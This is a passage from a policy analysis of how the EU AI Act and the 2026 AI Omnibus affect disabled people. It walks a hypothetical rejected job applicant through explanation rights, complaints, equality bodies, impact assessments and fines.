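Noori advises EDF's members to search the database for systems in their own country and report those that do not work. For filtered systems, they will no longer see which countries are affected or any argument they could challenge, which were two of the most useful items for disability organisations. They might learn from an entry only that a tool for benefits offices performs a "preparatory task". Authorities can still demand the full assessment, but the public cannot. The coalition's criticism is therefore more accurate after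 the Omnibus than it was in 2024.

### Risks or rights

Noori's deeper objection is that fixed risk categories miss cumulative harm and discrimination on several grounds at once. That objection would remain even if every provider classified its systems honestly.

A simple calculation shows how the harm can accumulate. Suppose a disabled applicant has to get past five automated stages to find a job, from the targeting of the advertisement to the scoring of a video interview. At each stage, the applicant is 90% as likely to get through as an equally qualified person without a disability. These disadvantages multiply, so the applicant is only 59% as likely to get through all five. US regulators use a rule of thumb that a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's suggests discrimination. The whole process would clearly fail that test even though each stage would pass it.

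The Act can deal with some of this. If one employer links all five stages, the European Commission's rule on combined systems would probably make them a single system, and the bias checks should cover the final result. The same reasoning could apply to Denmark's benefits agency, which, according to the toolkit, uses up to 60 algorithmic models to flag people for fraud investigation. This reasoning fails when the stages belong to different organisations. A company that sells interview software cannot know that an advertising platform has already excluded many disabled applicants.

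Discrimination on several grounds is also hard to detect because averages can hide it. A promotion tool could treat women, disabled people and racialised staff acceptably on average, yet never recommend a racialised woman with a disability. There would be too few such women to change any of the three averages much, so a provider would have to test the combination specifically.

Noori's allies wanted a rights-based law that would prohibit any use of AI incompatible with people's rights, however well the system works. EDF's 2021 demand to ban most of the uses on the high-risk list fits this approach. The approach has a clear advantage where the use itself is the problem, as with emotion recognition, because testing and documentation cannot fix an unsound inference.

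A rights-based law may not solve the two problems Noori describes. Rights claims also tend to concern one decision by one organisation, so a court would find it just as hard to add up five small disadvantages from five companies. Existing EU equality law is also weak on combined grounds. In *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* in 2016, a man argued that a pension rule disadvantaged him through his age and sexual orientation together. The Court of Justice held that the combination could not be discrimination under the EU's employment directive if neither ground was discrimination separately. An AI law that relied on that directive would have the same gap.

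The risk-based design also has an advantage for disabled people that Noori does not discuss. People can enforce a right only if they know it was violated, and rejected job applicants rarely learn how software ranked them. The Act requires the provider to look for bias before the system goes on sale, without waiting for a victim to come forward. Sparing most AI from heavy duties also makes strict rules for the rest easier to defend politically. But the protection depends on where lawmakers draw the line between the two groups, and EDF's experience with household technology shows that they can draw it in the wrong place for disabled people.

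The two approaches can coexist. The Act already contains outright bans, and data protection and equality law still apply. Noori's conclusion that the Act "is what we have" is therefore reasonable, and disability organisations can also try to change which systems count as high-risk. The European Commission must review the high-risk list every year and can add uses without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas. It could add another kind of workplace or benefits software, but not a voice-controlled door lock in a private home.

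## Whether the rules can be enforced

Most hiring software is on the high-risk list, so it is a fair test of the Act's remedies. Suppose that in early 2028 a woman with a spinal injury applies for an office job at a private company. Her CV has a 14-month gap from her time in hospital and rehabilitation. The company's software, which came onto the market that January, gives her 61 points out of 100. The recruiter interviews only applicants who score at least 70, so he or she rejects her.

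### Getting an explanation

A job applicant first has to find out that software was involved. Article 26(11) requires the employer to tell applicants when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. She can then use her right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the employer owes her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the system's output, so the employer can't refuse just because a recruiter made the final decision.

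The employer could still send her a useless explanation. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a guide for companies, notes that Article 86 does not specify what information an explanation must contain. The employer might tell her only that the software compared her CV with the job description and that a recruiter reviewed the result. She needs to know that the gap lowered her score from 74 to 61.

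EU data protection law may get her closer to that. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. In 2025 it added that people have a right to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, Article 86 arguably adds little meaningful protection to this.

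That is roughly right for this applicant, because the recruiter applied the 70-point threshold mechanically. If the recruiter had read every application and treated the score as one factor among several, the data protection right might not apply and she would need Article 86.

Neither right lets her see how the software treats other disabled applicants, which matters if she wants to prove a pattern. Article 86 also doesn't require the employer to answer in an accessible format or by a deadline, while some countries give rejected applicants only a few months to bring a discrimination claim. Noori advises EDF's members to help people use the right. That help will matter most for applicants who struggle with a dense letter.

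### Who can complain

If she suspects that the supplier never tested for bias, she can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act. EDF's own sources conflict on whether a disability organisation can also complain. The joint analysis published by Amnesty International lists the ability of public interest organisations to complain among the missing provisions, but Noori, one of its named contributors, writes in the toolkit that organisations can complain.

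Noori is right, because Article 85 lets "any natural or legal person" with grounds to consider that someone has infringed the Act complain, and the European Commission's *Recital 170* confirms this. An incorporated disability organisation is a legal person, so it can complain about the hiring software in its own name without having to identify a victim. This contradicts Milla Vidina of Equinet, who, according to the European Disability Forum, said at the toolkit's launch webinar that a complaint must come from an identifiable "affected party".

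The joint analysis is right that the Act also gives the applicant no right to have an organisation represent her. Data protection law lets her mandate a non-profit body to complain and go to court for her. Under the AI Act, a disability organisation can help her write her complaint or submit one of its own, but it has no right under Article 86 to an explanation of her rejection. She has to ask for that herself, or authorise someone to do so under national law.

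A more serious weakness is that the Act does not entitle her to a decision on her complaint. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, authorities must take complaints "into account" in their market surveillance and handle them under their own procedures. A data protection authority, by contrast, must investigate her complaint to an appropriate extent, and she can go to court if it ignores her for three months.

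The joint analysis concluded that the complaint right "lacks teeth". The regulator can inspect documents, training data and sometimes source code, and it can order a company to fix or withdraw a system. But the applicant cannot make the regulator use any of these powers on her behalf.

She may also have to complain to the European Commission. Noori's October 2025 guide to complaints directs all complaints about high-risk systems to national authorities, but since the AI Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office has had sole responsibility for some of these systems. It supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions that do not cover hiring. It also supervises systems built into very large online platforms. A candidate-ranking feature inside LinkedIn would probably fall under the AI Office. The employer using the feature would remain under national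 supervision, so a complaint about both LinkedIn and the employer would involve two regulators.

### Help from an equality body

The applicant can probably get the most help from her national equality body. Article 77 gives public bodies that enforce fundamental rights access to the documents about AI systems that they need for their work. If the equality body cannot tell from the documents whether the software discriminates, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

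Such a test could resolve her case. The authority could run a few hundred pairs of CVs through the software, identical except for a 14-month gap, and compare the scores. It would not need the records of real disabled applicants or the supplier's help interpreting its model. The Act requires the authority to organise the test within "a reasonable time" and to involve the equality body closely.

As Noori notes, a fundamental rights authority cannot order corrections under the AI Act. To get compensation, the applicant would have to rely on discrimination law, where she has a fairly good case because it concerns employment. Under the EU's employment equality directive of 2000, a rule that looks neutral but puts disabled people at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can justify it. Once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. The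 directive also fills the gap in the AI Act by requiring member states to let organisations with a legitimate interest, with her approval, act for her or support her in court.

In *Meister v Speech Design* in 2012, the Court of Justice ruled that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else. But it held that an employer's complete refusal to give information could count towards a presumption of discrimination.

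### The impact assessment

A fundamental rights impact assessment might have caught the problem before anyone applied. Noori writes that "developers" must carry out this assessment and consult disability organisations. But the coalition wrote in the joint analysis that deployers must carry it out, and that negotiators removed mandatory consultation in the last stages of negotiations.

The joint analysis is correct on both points. Article 27 places the duty on the organisation using the system and does not require it to consult. Noori cites Recital 96, but under that recital deployers "could" involve affected groups where appropriate. His recommendations are closer to the law, since he advises EDF's members to approach banks, insurers, and authorities that use high-risk AI.

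The distinction matters to the applicant because her employer is an ordinary private company. Article 27 covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It would cover a public hospital that used the same hiring software, but not her employer.

Even the hospital could still use the software, but it would have to identify who might be harmed, describe the risks and human oversight, and plan what to do if the risks materialised. The coalition objected, fairly, that nothing in the article explicitly requires a deployer to judge whether the risks are acceptable or to prevent them. A hospital could write that the tool may disadvantage people with gaps in their CVs, promise to review complaints, and go ahead, although discrimination law would still apply.

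### Fines and collective action

The Act poses a greater risk to the software's provider than to the employer's recruiter. A provider that fails to test for bias or make its software accessible can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An employer faces the same maximum if it breaches its duties under Article 26, including the duty to tell applicants about the software.

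That maximum applies only to breaches of the duties listed in Article 99(4), although Noori presents it as covering breaches of the Act's "other rules" generally. The list doesn't include the explanation in Article 86 or the impact assessment in Article 27. Member states must set the penalties for other infringements, so the penalty for ignoring the applicant's letter depends on her country.

She would receive none of the money. In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems to people claiming damages. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

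EDF asked for collective complaints in 2021, and the Act partly allows them. Article 110 adds the Act to the laws that approved organisations can enforce through the EU's system of collective actions for consumers. These organisations can ask a court to stop an infringement or to order redress for a whole group. This should help disabled customers of a bank or an insurer. A job applicant is probably not a consumer when dealing with an employer, so she would need a collective procedure under national law.

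### What the AI Omnibus changed

Her position would be much worse if the company rejected her in December 2026 than in 2028. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI Omnibus on 7 May 2026. Parliament adopted it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties were due to apply.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Noori's second edition gives August 2027 for high-risk systems in general, but the original date for hiring software was a year earlier.

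The right to an explanation, in Article 86, is in a different chapter, which lawmakers did not postpone. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it is of little use yet. It covers high-risk systems, and the article that makes listed systems high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Article 111(2) also generally exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the December 2027 date. Until that date, an applicant would do better to ask for her data under data protection law and bring a discrimination claim.

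Article 111(2) also creates a longer-lasting problem. If the hiring software had reached the market in November 2027 instead of January 2028, the rules for high-risk systems would not apply to it until its design changed significantly. The supplier could keep selling the same model to private employers for years, because only the date of the first sale counts. The August 2030 deadline applies only to public authorities' systems.

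The 2024 text had a similar exemption for systems on the market before August 2026. The delay extends that exemption to products released in the following 16 months. The wider exemption may matter more to disabled applicants than the delay itself, yet the European Disability Forum does not mention it in its list of six changes. How much it matters will depend on what counts as a significant change. Replacing the model that scores applicants would probably count, but suppliers have a reason to present every update as minor.

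The institutions justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards and national authorities were late. This reason has some merit, since suppliers would otherwise have had to comply without agreed standards and, in some countries, without a regulator to consult. But it does not help people rejected by biased software before December 2027. EDF says the Omnibus as a whole increases the risk of discrimination, particularly for disabled people.

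EDF also objects that equality bodies lost direct access to documents. Under the 2024 text, the applicant's equality body could ask the supplier or employer for them. It now has to ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them "without undue delay". The institutions say the change is meant to reinforce cooperation between the authorities.

EDF's description is accurate but incomplete. Under the Omnibus, equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly. A 2024 directive gave member states until June 2026 to provide these bodies with effective access to information in cases of disability discrimination at work. Where governments have done this, the applicant loses little. The two versions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* show that the new right is also wider in one respect, since it covers "any information or documentation",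 while the old one covered only documentation about systems on the high-risk list.

The AI literacy duty has changed less than EDF suggests. Employers previously had to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent" that staff understood AI well enough. They now have to help staff develop that understanding, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Lawmakers argued that the stricter wording especially burdened small companies. EDF fears that poorly trained staff will rely too heavily on AI when making decisions about matters such as disability benefits.

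That fear is reasonable for the applicant's recruiter, who may never have asked why the software marks down gaps in a CV. But the old duty didn't guarantee a competent recruiter either. From December 2027, a separate rule will require employers to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The weaker literacy duty does the most harm before then, because it is one of the few duties the recruiter's employer has under the Act during that period.

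The Omnibus also reduces the maximum fines for mid-sized companies, another change missing from EDF's list. Fines for small companies were already capped at the lower of two limits, a fixed sum or a share of turnover, and this rule now also covers "small mid-caps". For a hiring-software company in that category with €100 million in turnover, the maximum fine for a high-risk breach falls from €15 million to €3 million.

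EDF welcomed one part of the Omnibus, a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers both systems made for this purpose and those that can readily produce such material because they lack reasonable safeguards. It does not help the job applicant, but it helps a disabled woman whose photograph someone has "nudified" more than the ban on exploiting disability does, because it does not require proof of significant harm.

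EDF still criticised lawmakers for adding a major new prohibition to a law meant to simplify the rules, without allowing enough time for consultation. Lawmakers considered the prohibition urgent because "nudification" apps were spreading. EDF's procedural point is fair, though a separate law would have taken longer to protect people.

Other critics think the Omnibus did too little for business. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act over-regulates high-risk AI and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", since the EU mainly gave itself more time. She has a point about suppliers of new hiring software, who will face largely the same duties in December 2027 as they would have in August 2026. But the delay does affect applicants, especially because older software can stay outside the rules.

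### Are the national authorities ready?

Member states had to name their fundamental rights authorities by 2 November 2024 and their market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025. In July 2026, lawmakers were still citing delays in naming authorities, but they did not say which countries were late or how many. An applicant has to check the Commission's online lists for her own country's authorities.

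Noori expects most regulators to lack expertise in accessibility at first, which may leave them unable to judge a disabled person's case. The Act requires these authorities to have staff who understand AI, data protection and fundamental rights, among other subjects, but it does not list accessibility. Noori urges EDF's members to offer their expertise.

The delays also make EDF's complaint about document access more serious. An equality body that relies on the AI Act now depends on the market surveillance authority for both the documents and the technical test. If its country has no working authority, the equality body can use only its powers under other laws.
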